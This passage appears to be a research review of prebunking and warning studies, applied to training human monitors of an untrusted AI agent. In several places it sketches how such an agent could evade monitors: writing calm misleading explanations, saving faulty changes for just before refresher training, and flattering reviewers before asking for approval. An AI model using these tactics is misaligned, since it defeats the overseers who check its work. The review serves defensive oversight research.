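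| Payment for correct answers | 7.3 | 167 |

All three treatments help people catch slightly more bad outputs. A trial that used only false items would make the treatments look about equally good, although inoculation adds 30 false alarms and payment removes 31. The benefit of payment suggests that many survey participants could already judge better but had little reason to try. Monitors already have a professional reason to be accurate, so payment might help them less.

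The estimate for inoculation is weak, though, because it comes from only 729 inoculated people, and the interval for d-prime includes a small improvement. The researchers also reduced graded ratings to true or false, discarded answers at the midpoint of scales that had one, and excluded about 28% of participants. These steps could have hidden a small improvement. In the same data, inoculation seems to have increased strictness more among people with a higher degree than among those who had not gone beyond high school. That might matter for monitors, who tend to be well educated, but it is one of a great many comparisons in a small group.

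Pfänder and Altay have been working on a similar analysis of individual data, which could have settled the dispute. When they presented it in June 2025, in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, they had gathered 13 experiments, none of them on inoculation. They concluded that it was not yet clear whether interventions against misinformation help people tell true information from false or just make them sceptical. No final results seem to have appeared since.

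In an earlier paper, *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, Pfänder and Altay (2025) pooled 67 articles with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. People already rated true news as much more accurate than false news (d = 1.12, 1.01 to 1.22), but they erred towards doubting true news (d = 0.32, 0.24 to 0.39). Extra suspicion would make that error worse. A monitor whose agent has been right for months may instead err towards accepting false outputs, and might benefit from some added suspicion.

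Prebunking probably makes people slightly better at telling misinformation from reliable information, at least for items that resemble those in the training. The evidence that it does so without making them more suspicious comes mainly from one research group, so operators would do well to measure false alarms rather than assume they will stay the same.

### Recognising a technique and recognising a falsehood

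Part of the dispute may come from what researchers count as a bad item. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, focuses on evidence of manipulation in a claim, whether or not a fact-checker has rated it false. Its example is a headline about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The headline was technically true, but it implied that the vaccine had caused the death, and there was no evidence of that at the time.

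This definition suits monitors in one way, since an untrusted model can also mislead with true statements. But a person can become better at recognising manipulation without becoming better at recognising falsehood. Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024) found that neither inoculation nor accuracy prompts (reminders to consider whether something is true) increased accuracy discernment alone, but the combination did. The individual-data analysis also found little benefit from accuracy prompts alone (a change in d-prime of 0.044, with an interval from −0.101 to 0.203).

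One plausible explanation is that learning about manipulation directs people's attention to how a message is written, and the reminder directs it back to whether the message is correct. An engineer who has just taken a course on false urgency might notice that an agent's explanation of a change is pushy and still not ask whether the change is safe. The explanation could be pushy for a good reason, such as a flaw that is leaking passwords, and a calm explanation could accompany a change that creates such a flaw. A course for monitors should therefore probably pair each manipulation technique with a factual check, such as looking up whether the deadline is real when an explanation sounds urgent.

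### Trials on YouTube, Instagram and Twitter

Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, tested prebunking outside the laboratory, where people come across it while doing something else. They made five short videos about common manipulation techniques and ran some of them as YouTube advertisements aimed at people who watch US political news. Within 24 hours, viewers answered a quiz question about the technique they had seen, and they recognised it about 5% to 10% more often than people who had not seen the video.

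An Instagram trial found a much larger gain. In *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) showed 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34 a 19-second video about emotional manipulation. The video used an invented headline, "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer", as its weakened example. One to ten days later, 403 people who had watched at least half of the video and 403 who had not seen it judged whether another invented headline used fearmongering or a false dilemma, which presents two options as if there were no others.

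Among viewers, 59.6% answered correctly, compared with 38.2% of the control group, a difference of 21.4 percentage points (14.6 to 28.0). Five months later the difference was 22.2 points (14.9 to 30.0), although the respondents were probably different people.

The result is hard to interpret as a gain in judgement. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The control group did worse than that, and viewers did only about 10 points better than guessing. The question had a single headline and no honest one for comparison. Someone who remembered only that the video was about fear would have picked the right answer. Users counted as viewers only if they watched enough of the video. About 12% of those the campaign reached did so, and they may have been more interested in the subject to begin with. Instagram does not allow true random assignment, so the researchers used birth months to set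 aside a control group.

Some of these problems would be smaller for monitors. An employer can require them all to take a course, so the results for people who watched the video are more relevant than those for everyone who scrolled past it. But the quiz asked people to name a technique in a headline they knew they were examining, whereas a monitor has to notice the technique unprompted during a working day and then act on it.

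The trial that measured people's later behaviour found no effect. In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (2025), Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues targeted 967,640 Twitter users who followed accounts that had posted misinformation with either a prebunking video or an unrelated one. If the prebunking video worked, its viewers would have posted fewer angry and fearful messages and fewer links to unreliable sites. In the first of two studies, about 0.47% of the posts with links led to unreliable sites in both groups. The second, larger study found no meaningful change in behaviour either.

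This is weak evidence that the video failed, because only about 7.5% of the targeted users saw it. If the video had made each viewer share 20% fewer unreliable links, the group's total would have fallen by about 1.5%, which would be easy to miss. The researchers also found that measuring over different periods, from an hour to several days, could produce statistically significant effects in opposite directions. A company that used months of review records to judge its training could mislead itself in the same way unless it chose the period in advance.

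### Reading false material all day

In most trials, people judge a few dozen items at most. A monitor might read thousands of messages from the same agent, and some false claims will come up repeatedly. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* is closer to this than most trials, because participants were shown a series of false messages. One treatment, which was about accuracy, made people slightly better at recognising false statements that argued for delaying climate action (d = 0.11, 0.02 to 0.27). A treated person would have about a 53% chance of doing better than an untreated one. The treatment made almost no difference for true statements in favour of delay, or for true or false statements in favour of action. People therefore did not become suspicious of everything, but these analyses were exploratory.

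Protection this small could easily wear off under steady exposure. Repetition makes claims seem truer, even to people who know they are false, and van der Linden and colleagues note in their consensus statement that belief increases most with the first few exposures. An agent might say in many reports that a certain security test often fails for no reason. By the time a real fault makes the test fail, the engineer may have read this excuse ten times and no longer think to check it. A single course at the start of the job seems poorly suited to preventing this. Having someone verify a recurring claim the first time it appears, and record the answer where every monitor can see it, would probably help more.

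### Practising with a chatbot

Unlike a lecture or video, a chatbot can respond to what a particular person already believes. Szabó and colleagues built one called Forty, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, and tested it on 61 people. Forty argued against a true claim, such as one about dental hygiene, and led the person through refuting four common misconceptions about it. Each participant worked through four topics. They talked to Forty about one, read an essay supporting the true claim for another, wrote their own refutations for another, and had no preparation for the remaining one. They then read a persuasive essay full of misinformation and rated their certainty about the true claim on a 15-point scale.

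The essay lowered certainty by an average of 0.5 points after the conversation with Forty, 1.62 after writing, 1.8 after reading and 2.18 with no preparation. The difference between Forty and no preparation was statistically significant (p = 0.001), but a test across all four conditions was not (p = 0.09). After adjusting for differences between people and topics, Forty's estimated benefit was only 0.32 points, which could have been due to chance.

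The ranking also depends on the starting point. Measured from before the preparation, certainty fell least among people who had read the supporting essay (0.54 points, compared with 1.35 with Forty). The trial shows that people will take part in this kind of training and may benefit from it, but it had too few participants to establish that a chatbot works better than something to read.

The approach could still suit monitors better than a game about news. A chatbot could invent misleading explanations for faulty changes in the company's own code, track which ones an engineer accepts, and give the engineer more practice with those. The operator would need to trust this chatbot more than the agent under review, since an adversary who controlled it could teach engineers to overlook the faults the adversary planned to introduce.

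Forty's test was also easy in one important way, because the misleading essay used the same four misconceptions that people had just practised refuting. McGuire's students, too, resisted arguments that had already been refuted far better than new ones when the attack followed immediately.

### False items that nobody wrote to defeat the training

All of this research has the same limitation. Researchers chose or wrote the false items to represent ordinary misinformation or to illustrate the techniques in the course. Nobody studied the course and then wrote items to fool people who had taken it.

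That might take little effort. The Instagram video taught viewers to be wary of the fear in a headline that linked yoga to a "terrifying full body cancer". Someone who had watched it could write, "Ten-year study finds higher cancer rates among regular yoga users". That claim would be just as false if no such study existed, but it contains nothing the video taught people to notice. An untrusted model could rewrite its explanations in the same way in seconds.

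The training could make monitors easier to fool than untrained ones when the adversary writes calmly. A person who learns that manipulative messages are emotional may come to treat a calm, detailed message as a sign of honesty. A trial with fixed items would not reveal this effect, because its manipulative items keep the features taught in the course.

Researchers could test, without much new equipment, whether prebunking still works against falsehoods designed to get past it. They would give the course materials to skilled writers or a language model, ask for false items that trained people will believe, and keep the most successful ones over several rounds. If trained readers still told true items from false ones better than untrained readers did, that would be much stronger evidence for using prebunking with monitors than another large trial on ordinary headlines.

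## Follow-up trials: how fast the protection fades

A monitor may first meet a misleading explanation weeks after a training course, but most prebunking trials test people on the day of the treatment. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, followed people for about a month. They ran five preregistered experiments with 11,759 people in the United States and compared three treatments:

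- *Text.* People read a message that prepared them for a misleading petition, which suggests that scientists disagree about whether humans are warming the planet. Later they read the petition and estimated what percentage of climate scientists accept that humans are responsible.
- *Game.* People played Bad News, then rated the reliability of posts that used manipulation techniques.
- *Video.* People watched a 30-second video about emotional language, then rated how manipulative ten posts were. Each post appeared at random in a manipulative or a neutral version, and the score was the gap between the two kinds.

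Some people also received a booster after eight or nine days. The table gives effect sizes (d) against an untreated group, with 95% intervals.

| Treatment | Same day | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 (0.58 to 0.90) | 0.38 (0.21 to 0.56) | 0.28 (0.09 to 0.47) | 0.48 (0.29 to 0.66) |
| Game | 0.78 (0.54 to 1.02) | 0.24 (−0.01 to 0.50) | no clear effect | no clear effect |
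| Video | 0.30 (0.23 to 0.36) | no test | 0.23 (0.09 to 0.37) | 0.44 (0.30 to 0.58) |

The text result is the least relevant to monitors. The text stated the scientific consensus, and participants were tested on that consensus, so they only had to remember one fact. The game and the video taught techniques that people had to apply to new posts. However, the game's score is based only on manipulative posts, so some of its large initial effect may come from people becoming more suspicious of all posts.

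### Working out the half-life

If protection loses the same share of its strength each day, one can summarise the loss as a half-life, the time it takes the effect to fall by half. For an effect that falls from d₀ to d₁ over t days, the half-life is t × ln 2 ÷ ln(d₀/d₁). The unrounded effect sizes give:

- text, from day 0 to day 8: 8.5 days
- text, from day 0 to day 29: 21 days
- text, from day 8 to day 29: 47 days
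- game, from day 0 to day 9: 5.4 days
- video, from day 0 to day 29: 81 days

If the rate is constant, the three text figures should agree, but they are far apart. Taken at face value, they suggest that people lose about half of the protection in the first week or so and much less in the following three weeks. Maertens and colleagues compare the loss to an exponential forgetting curve, but an exponential curve has a single half-life, and these figures suggest a curve that drops steeply and then flattens more sharply than an exponential would.

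The data are too noisy to settle this. A constant half-life of 15 days would give effects of 0.51 on day 8 and 0.19 on day 29, both inside the intervals. A rough calculation from the intervals gives a range of 5 to 37 days for the 8.5-day estimate and 12 to 76 days for the 21-day estimate. The game's effect might have vanished by day 9, but if it was at the top of its interval, its half-life was about 14 days.

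By the last test, just under half of the participants in the text and game experiments had dropped out, as had 60% of those in the final video experiment. Dropout was similar across groups, so the comparisons are probably fair, but people who return for a third survey may be unusually conscientious and may remember more than those who left. Employers can require all monitors to return, including the less conscientious ones, so the average monitor might forget faster than the volunteers who stayed.

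McGuire predicted that protection against new arguments would grow at first. Maertens and colleagues instead found that protection faded fastest at the start. The text experiment is a poor test of McGuire's prediction because participants faced the same petition they had been prepared for, but the game's effect on unfamiliar posts also fell. An operator therefore has little reason to leave a gap between the course and the first day of reviewing.

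### Testing people makes the protection last

The video's half-life of 81 days is surprisingly long compared with the game's 5.4 days, and Maertens and colleagues write in their discussion that video effects lost significance within two weeks. A difference in design probably explains the discrepancy. In the third experiment, separate groups took the test on the same day and two weeks later, so nobody who took the later test had practised. In the fifth, which produced the figures in the table, everyone rated posts straight after the video and again 29 days later. Maertens and colleagues count that first test as a kind of booster.

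In *Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test*, Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024) tested people 48 hours after they watched a video. Those who had also taken a test immediately after the video were better than the control group at telling untrustworthy posts from neutral ones (d = 0.42). Those who took their first test at 48 hours were no better than the control group (d = 0.01). A second experiment, with a game, gave very similar results.

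Most of the trials in the previous section tested people immediately, and the test itself may have helped them remember the lesson. Reviewers who watch a video and go back to work without a test are more like the group whose protection had disappeared within two days.

Repeated tests seem to extend the effect much further. *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* (2021), which reports three earlier experiments on Bad News, found that the game's effect stayed stable for at least three months when the researchers tested players regularly. The retests came after 1, 5 and 13 weeks, according to study notes in 1cademy's *Design of Experiment 1 Testing Longitudinal Effects of Inoculation Interventions*. Without regular testing, the effect was no longer significant after two months. A third experiment found no sign that players had memorised their earlier answers. The experiments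 were small, with 151 to 194 people each, but the result fits Capewell and colleagues' larger ones.

However, the lasting effect in the 2021 experiments was that players rated fake news as less reliable, so regular testing may have preserved general suspicion as well as any improvement in judgement.

### Why a reminder of the threat did so little

Maertens and colleagues explain these results with what they call the *memory-motivation model*. In McGuire's account, feeling threatened is what motivates people to resist. The newer model gives motivation a more limited job:

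1. The treatment warns people and teaches them something about how others might mislead them.
2. People who feel motivated to protect themselves learn and remember more of the lesson.
3. How much they still remember largely determines how well they resist later.
4. A booster works by refreshing that memory.

The final video experiment used three boosters to try to separate the effects of memory and motivation. One repeated the original video. A "memory" booster explained again how emotional language is used to manipulate people, without the warning or the emotional music. A "threat" booster used the music and warned about manipulation but didn't explain how manipulation works. After 29 days, the effect was 0.44 with the memory booster, 0.26 with the threat booster and 0.25 with the repeated video, compared with 0.23 for people who received no booster.

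A warning alone therefore added almost nothing. For monitors, a weekly email with the reminder "remember that the agent may try to mislead you" would be a threat booster, while a worked example of how an agent hid a failed test would be a memory booster.

The experiment is weaker evidence against motivation itself, because the threat booster did not make people more motivated (d = 0.02). It doesn't show what would happen if a trainer did raise motivation a month after the course. John Banas, who reviewed the paper, doubted in the *Peer Review File* that the threat booster was ever going to work, since it gave people nothing to think through. Sagarin and colleagues' method of showing people that they had just fallen for something might work where music and a general warning failed.

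The trials also suggest that remembering what a course said is partly separate from using it, which fits poorly with the memory half of the model. Repeating the video improved people's scores on a recall test slightly more than the memory booster did (d = 0.33 against 0.27), yet it barely improved their judgement of posts. The game's booster, a five-minute version with a new scenario, clearly improved recall, but people who played it were not significantly better at rating posts after 29 days than people who had never played.

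The evidence that memory drives the effect is also mostly correlational. People who remember a video well may judge posts better because they are more attentive or better readers. A quiz on the course material would show an operator whether monitors remember it, but not whether they can still catch a misleading explanation.

After 29 days, the effect was 0.48 among readers who got the text booster and 0.28 among those who read the message only once, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.085). Only the memory video did much better than no booster, and that is one result from one experiment.

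### A second game, with a longer series of tests

In *Reports on Task WP2.2 (inoculation and diffusion)*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2022) describe a trial that tested each person only once. People played Bad Vaxx, a 15-minute game about vaccine misinformation that ends with a practice exercise and immediate feedback, then took the test on a random day in the following month.

The effect was 0.76 over the first ten days and about 0.3 in each of the next two ten-day periods, when it was no longer statistically significant. This is the same steep fall and then flattening, but the confidence intervals are very wide. The interval for the first ten days runs from 0.04 to 1.47 and seems to be based on fewer than 50 people, although the whole trial had 3,805. Among players who repeated the game on about day 10, the effect was 0.43 in the second period and 1.13 in the third. Protection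 is unlikely to almost triple while people are forgetting the lesson, so the 1.13 is probably inflated by chance.

The trial also asked players to write a short message that would protect someone who had not played. Readers of these messages gained little (d = 0.13, which could be due to chance). When those readers then wrote their own messages, they kept general advice such as checking sources but left out the specific manipulation techniques. This evidence suggests that an operator could not train one monitor and rely on that person to pass the lesson on to the rest of the team.

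### Prebunking during an election

In a test in the weeks around the 2024 US presidential election, the protection faded more slowly. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, gave 5,432 registered voters either prebunking written by GPT-4o or material on an unrelated voting topic. Most received it through a chatbot, and about a tenth read it as an article. Participants then read real articles making false or unsupported claims about voter fraud or inaccurate voter rolls, and rated their agreement with the claims from 0 to 10.

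Prebunking lowered agreement by 0.32 points immediately. Among the 4,385 people who answered a second survey 7 to 22 days later, agreement was still 0.20 points lower, about 63% of the original effect. That implies a half-life between 10 and 32 days, depending on the average delay, which is compatible with the 21 days from the text experiment. Everyone had answered the questions immediately after the treatment, which may have helped them remember the treatment.

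The prebunking had a larger effect on claims it didn't directly refute. People prepared for rumours about voter rolls also became less likely to believe rumours about voter fraud, and vice versa. The reduction was 0.48 points immediately and 0.44 at the second survey. This is encouraging for cross-protection, but both sets of rumours concern cheating in elections, and the chatbot used general facts about election security that apply to both. A monitor who learns to spot one false excuse for a failed test might similarly become more careful about other failed tests, but no better at noticing a misleading claim about who has permission to read a database.

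Trust in the national election, by contrast, rose by 0.16 points at first, but by the second survey the difference was 0.08 and could have been chance. Meanwhile, the election result had shifted Republicans' trust by about a whole point, far more than any effect of the prebunking. Similarly, six months of useful work by an agent, or one alarming incident in the news, may affect a monitor's general trust in the agent more than the prebunking course did.

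### Daily practice and repeated warnings

Unlike the participants in any of these trials, monitors judge outputs every day. If a single test can help people remember a lesson, a day of reviewing outputs might too, and monitors would then need fewer refreshers than the half-lives suggest.

Daily work, though, gives monitors little practice at catching bad outputs. If a monitor reviews 50 outputs a day and 1% are bad, they see one bad output every two days on average. They miss some of these and seldom find out which. Approval is almost always the right decision, so monitors who don't deliberately practice the techniques from the course may get much more practice at trusting the agent than at using them.

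Ordinary prebunking risks making people more likely to mistake real news for false, and feedback could correct this. According to *Feedback exercises boost discernment of misinformation for gamified inoculation*, prebunking games did more to improve players' ability to tell real news from false when they included exercises that told players whether they had judged an item correctly. This was mainly because players became more accurate about real news. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) tested five kinds of training, including repeated practice with feedback, on 1,200 people. The best of the five improved people's ability to identify fake images by up to 13 percentage points without reducing their trust in real ones.

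An operator could add items already known to be faulty or correct to the monitors' ordinary queue and reveal the answer after each decision. Some should be faulty changes with reassuring explanations, and others should be correct changes with explanations that seem pushy. If all the planted items were faulty, monitors would learn that a strange explanation always means a fault. The planted items would also let the operator track missed faults and false alarms over time.

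Repeated warnings are likely to work less well than repeated practice. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2018) studied habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. They used brain scans and eye tracking to measure people's attention to computer security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell with repetition and recovered only partly between days. In a three-week field experiment, people also became less likely to heed warnings about the permissions that phone apps requested. Changing the warnings' appearance slowed the decline considerably.

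A computer warning that interrupts someone many times a day is more repetitive than a weekly lesson, so the result applies most directly to a banner above every agent message or an adviser model that often gives warnings. It may also help explain why the repeated video did so little for people's judgement even though they remembered it. A refresher with a new example each time seems safer than repeating the same video. Changing only the colours and layout might hold a monitor's attention for longer, but it would teach nothing new.

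### How often to refresh the training

An operator can use the half-lives to choose roughly how often to repeat the training. If protection has a half-life of h days and the operator repeats the training every t days, the share of protection left just before each refresher is 2^(−t/h).

| Time between refreshers | Half-life of 5.4 days | Half-life of 8.5 days | Half-life of 21 days |
|---|---|---|---|
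| 7 days | 41% | 57% | 79% |
| 14 days | 17% | 32% | 63% |
| 30 days | 2% | 9% | 37% |

To keep at least half of the initial protection, an operator would need to give a refresher about every five days based on the game's figures, every eight or nine days based on the early text figures, and every three weeks based on the text figures for the whole month. Weekly refreshers are a reasonable starting point for a newly trained monitor. The operator could move to every three weeks if the fading does slow down, or if the monitor still judges planted items well. Five minutes a week is a little over four hours a year, so time is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

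This calculation assumes that monitors forget at the same rate as survey participants, that each refresher restores the full initial effect, that people don't get bored with the refreshers, and that monitors get no other useful practice. No trial has shown that refreshers keep restoring the full effect over many rounds. These experiments provide no evidence beyond 13 weeks, and monitors may hold their jobs for years. One reviewer in the *Peer Review File* objected to calling 30 days "long-term", and the researchers replied that memory research uses the term for anything longer than a few seconds.

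When the initial effect is small, its size also matters more than the interval between refreshers. In the pooled trials, prebunking widened the gap between belief in true and false items by only 0.20. If that effect fell by half, to 0.10, a trained person would have about a 53% chance of doing better than an untrained one. Frequent refreshers can preserve a skill, but they would not turn an effect this small into strong protection.

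An untrusted model that can see the monitors' training calendar could also behave well after each course and save its faulty change for the day before the next one. With a half-life of 5.4 days and a refresher every two weeks, only 17% of the initial protection would remain by then, while the average measured in a trial that tested monitors throughout the two weeks would be about 46%. Holding refreshers on irregular dates that the model cannot see would make waiting less effective. Planting test items on random days would help for the same reason, and the items could include any new techniques the operator has found since the last course.

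## Experiments in which an AI does the persuading and people are warned or trained

Most of the evidence on prebunking comes from material that cannot reply to the reader, such as headlines, posts and essays. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a study of tools for spotting manipulative chatbots, points out that it is unclear whether the protection carries over to conversations, where helpful and manipulative messages alternate and people have to act before the conversation is over. A monitor who questions an agent about its work is in this situation.

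In several recent experiments, researchers warned or trained people before exposing them to an AI that was trying to influence them. Some treatments removed about half of the AI's influence, and others removed none. Much of the difference seems to come from what people learned about the AI's motives.

### Playing the part of a language model

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested LLMimic, a game of about 15 minutes in which the player acts as a language model in training. Players first predict the next word of a text, then learn to answer questions by copying examples. Finally, they choose between two acceptable answers and score points for picking the one rated higher by a reward model, a program that stands in for human approval. They also write persuasive messages about losing weight and see how a model tailors emotional appeals to its reader.

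The researchers randomly assigned 274 Americans to play the game or watch a video about the history of AI. Each person then talked to a chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children, asked for money without giving a cause, or steered them towards a particular hotel.

The game cut the odds that the chatbot would succeed by 42% (odds ratio 0.58, interval 0.34 to 0.99). The odds are the number of people who gave in divided by the number who did not, so the share of people who gave in fell by less than 42%. In the control group, 32.4% of people paid the chatbot that gave no cause. If the game's average effect applied to that chatbot, about 22% of players would have paid it. The interval only just excludes no effect, and participants knew that no real money would leave their accounts.

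Players became harder to persuade in all three scenarios, including the two that Fan and colleagues consider ethical. The researchers acknowledge that the game seems to build general resistance to both manipulation and legitimate persuasion. Players may have been more discerning about how much to give. Among people who paid, players gave more than the control group to the charity ($71.81 against $62.45) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43.18 against $60.82). But the groups were small, and the difference could easily be due to chance. A monitor with the same general resistance would approve fewer code changes, whether good or bad.

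It is also unclear why the game worked. Players scored higher than the control group on an AI literacy questionnaire, but people with higher scores were no harder to persuade. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups. An engineer who reviews AI-written code probably already knows how developers train models, so they might learn less from the game than a member of the public. Fan and colleagues did not test whether the effect lasted.

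### A one-paragraph warning

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand tested a much shorter intervention, a paragraph that people read before talking to a chatbot about politics. It explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can have motives beyond giving accurate information, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue.

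In the first of two experiments, GPT-4.1 argued with 1,992 Americans about housing policy, using either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, Grok 4.5 argued with 1,216 Americans, each about one of 15 questions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage. The model argued against each person's starting view, or for a randomly chosen side if that view was near the middle of the scale.

Across both experiments, the warnings reduced attitude change by an average of 48.1% (36.8% to 59.5%), with the percentage calculated separately for each topic and type of warning. In points on a 100-point scale, the average reduction was 2.06, about a quarter of the 8.42 points that unwarned people moved on average. The 8.42 is very uncertain (0.50 to 16.34), so it seems safer to say that the warnings removed between a quarter and a half of the movement.

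The second experiment also tested whether knowing the AI's goal helps. One group read the general paragraph and then learned whether the AI had been instructed to persuade them to agree or disagree with the question they were about to discuss. The two warnings together reduced attitude change by 3.50 points, compared with 3.23 for the general paragraph alone. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.86).

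This warning did better than Maertens and colleagues' threat booster, another bare warning, which added almost nothing to a prebunking video. Timing may explain part of the difference. Orchinik and Rand's participants read the warning just before the conversation and reported their attitudes just after it, whereas Maertens and colleagues tested their booster about three weeks later. Nobody followed up Orchinik and Rand's participants, so the experiments don't show how long the warning would protect a monitor who read it once. An operator could display it every time a monitor opens an explanation, but people tend to stop noticing warnings they see every day.

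The warning did not clearly reduce people's trust in generative AI in general (a fall of 0.83 points, which could be chance). Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning was at least partly targeted. But someone can trust AI in general and still dismiss a sound argument from a particular chatbot. Every chatbot in these experiments was trying to persuade, so the experiments could not show whether warned people would still listen to an honest one.

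### Labels and general cautions

Telling people only that a message came from an AI seems to do very little to make it less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it. The messages moved people's views by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Compared with no label, the AI label changed that average by 0.11 points (−1.73 to 1.96).

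*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a plain AI label, without the word "expert", which might have offset some distrust of AI. The plain label did not measurably reduce persuasion either. British adults who talked to an unlabelled chatbot moved 12.6 points towards its position, and those who saw a prominent AI label moved 13.1 points. The experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. The label gave people almost no new information, since 98–99% of every group, including the unlabelled one, said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot.

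Labels that identify content as AI-generated can work when the source bears directly on whether the content is true. In the two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. The source matters there because a photograph is evidence of an event only if a camera took it. A monitor who reads an AI's explanation of a code change is judging an argument, which can be sound whoever wrote it. The monitor also already knows that an AI wrote the explanation, so a label saying so would add no information.

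Warnings about a specific AI failing have also had disappointing results. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter and agree with their users. They had 2,610 people discuss a real dispute from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. Some saw a banner above the chat throughout. One version said that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". Another added that this has harmed people's relationships and well-being.

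Both banners made people trust the chatbot slightly less (d = −0.18 and −0.16 for trust in its morals) and see it as slightly less objective (−0.11 for both). But the banners did not clearly make people less convinced that they had been in the right (−0.08 and −0.09) or more willing to apologise or make amends (0.06 and −0.01). Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such labels may offer a false sense of protection. For example, if an operator added a banner and then found in a survey that monitors trusted the agent less, the operator might wrongly conclude that the agent could no longer mislead them.

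The banners' effects on trust and on influence may differ less than they seem to, though. The effects on trust were also small, and the intervals include a reduction of up to 0.20 in people's conviction that they were right, so the banners may have helped a little.

One explanation the researchers give is that flattery works by making people feel understood, and the banners did not change how understood people felt. An untrusted model could use this by complimenting a monitor on a careful review before asking for approval. The monitor might recognise the flattery and still read the next paragraph less critically.

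Two other experiments support the same conclusion. In *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested an AI assistant that offered biased suggestions while people wrote. According to The Transmitter, participants wrote essays on contentious subjects such as the death penalty, and most called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. Their attitudes moved towards the position the suggestions favoured, and warning them about the bias before or after they used the assistant made no difference. The assistant also had more influence than similar suggestions shown as fixed text, which is another reason not to assume that results from experiments with headlines apply to interactive systems.

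Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, studied political advertisements matched to people's personalities. In three studies with 1,767 participants in total, a pop-up warning about the targeting had no meaningful effect on how persuasive people found the advertisements.

### Warnings that suggest a motive

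*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) may help explain why Orchinik and Rand's paragraph worked when these other cautions did not. Its experiment compared an even-handed caution with more pointed ones. The 2,144 participants were Americans who held an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to remain truthful, tried to persuade each of them of the view that most academic economists hold.

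According to the preprint *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, a quarter of participants read nothing before the conversation. Another quarter read a message saying that AI systems may still be biased despite efforts to make them balanced, and advising them to treat such systems as helpful tools and not as the final word on contested issues. A third group read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The last group read this too, along with facts and a photograph that linked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to that party.

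| Message before the conversation | Fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | not applicable |
| AI systems may be biased | about 1.17 | about 2%, could be chance |
| Training data favour the other party | 0.93 | 23% (9% to 35%) |
| The same, with details about Altman | 0.86 | 28% (16% to 40%) |

The even-handed caution described a flaw the developers were trying to fix. The party warnings suggested the AI was on the other side. Orchinik and Rand's paragraph likewise said that a model might have motives of its own and that someone could use it to manipulate the reader. People may resist an AI more when they think it is working against them than when they think it is merely unreliable. However, this pattern comes from comparing separate experiments with different subjects and models, and no experiment has tested it directly.

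In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, ChatGPT was correcting people's mistakes, so the warnings left them with less accurate beliefs. Among people who had strongly agreed with a misconception, 34.4% completely reversed their view without a warning, compared with 22.1% after the strongest warning. The researchers also told Democrats that the model leaned right and Republicans that the same model leaned left, and both groups became harder to persuade. This is troubling for monitors because a warning can increase people's resistance without helping them judge whether the AI is right.

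Participants who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more than the control group, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. Arguing more could help a monitor if it led to checks, such as asking the agent for a test result and then running the test. It would help less if the monitor argued with every explanation and had no way to settle the dispute.

### Showing people the persuader's instructions

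In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 1,500 participants talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 British policy proposals on behalf of a campaign. One group saw the AI label and a card quoting the chatbot's actual instructions, which were to argue for a named position, rely on facts and evidence, and conceal its persuasive goal.

These people moved 6.3 points towards the chatbot's position, about half as far as the other two groups. The estimated reduction compared with no disclosure was 6.77 points (4.36 to 9.19), or d = 0.25. This means a person who saw the card had about a 57% chance of moving less than someone who did not. The chatbot's program had no information about which group a person was in, so it could not adapt its approach to the card.

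People who saw the card found the conversation more manipulative than the control group did, and argued against the chatbot more in their minds. They felt colder towards it, but no angrier, and wrote slightly more messages (3.4 compared with 3.0). As in the party-bias experiment, the warning seems to have worked by making people engage more critically.

The card revealed the goal, the method and the concealment together, so it is unclear which part mattered. Learning that the chatbot had been instructed to hide something may have been enough to put people on their guard. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also note that the effect could weaken as people get used to such cards, and that a card's accuracy depends on the honesty of the organisation that writes it.

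### A warning that people had little reason to act on

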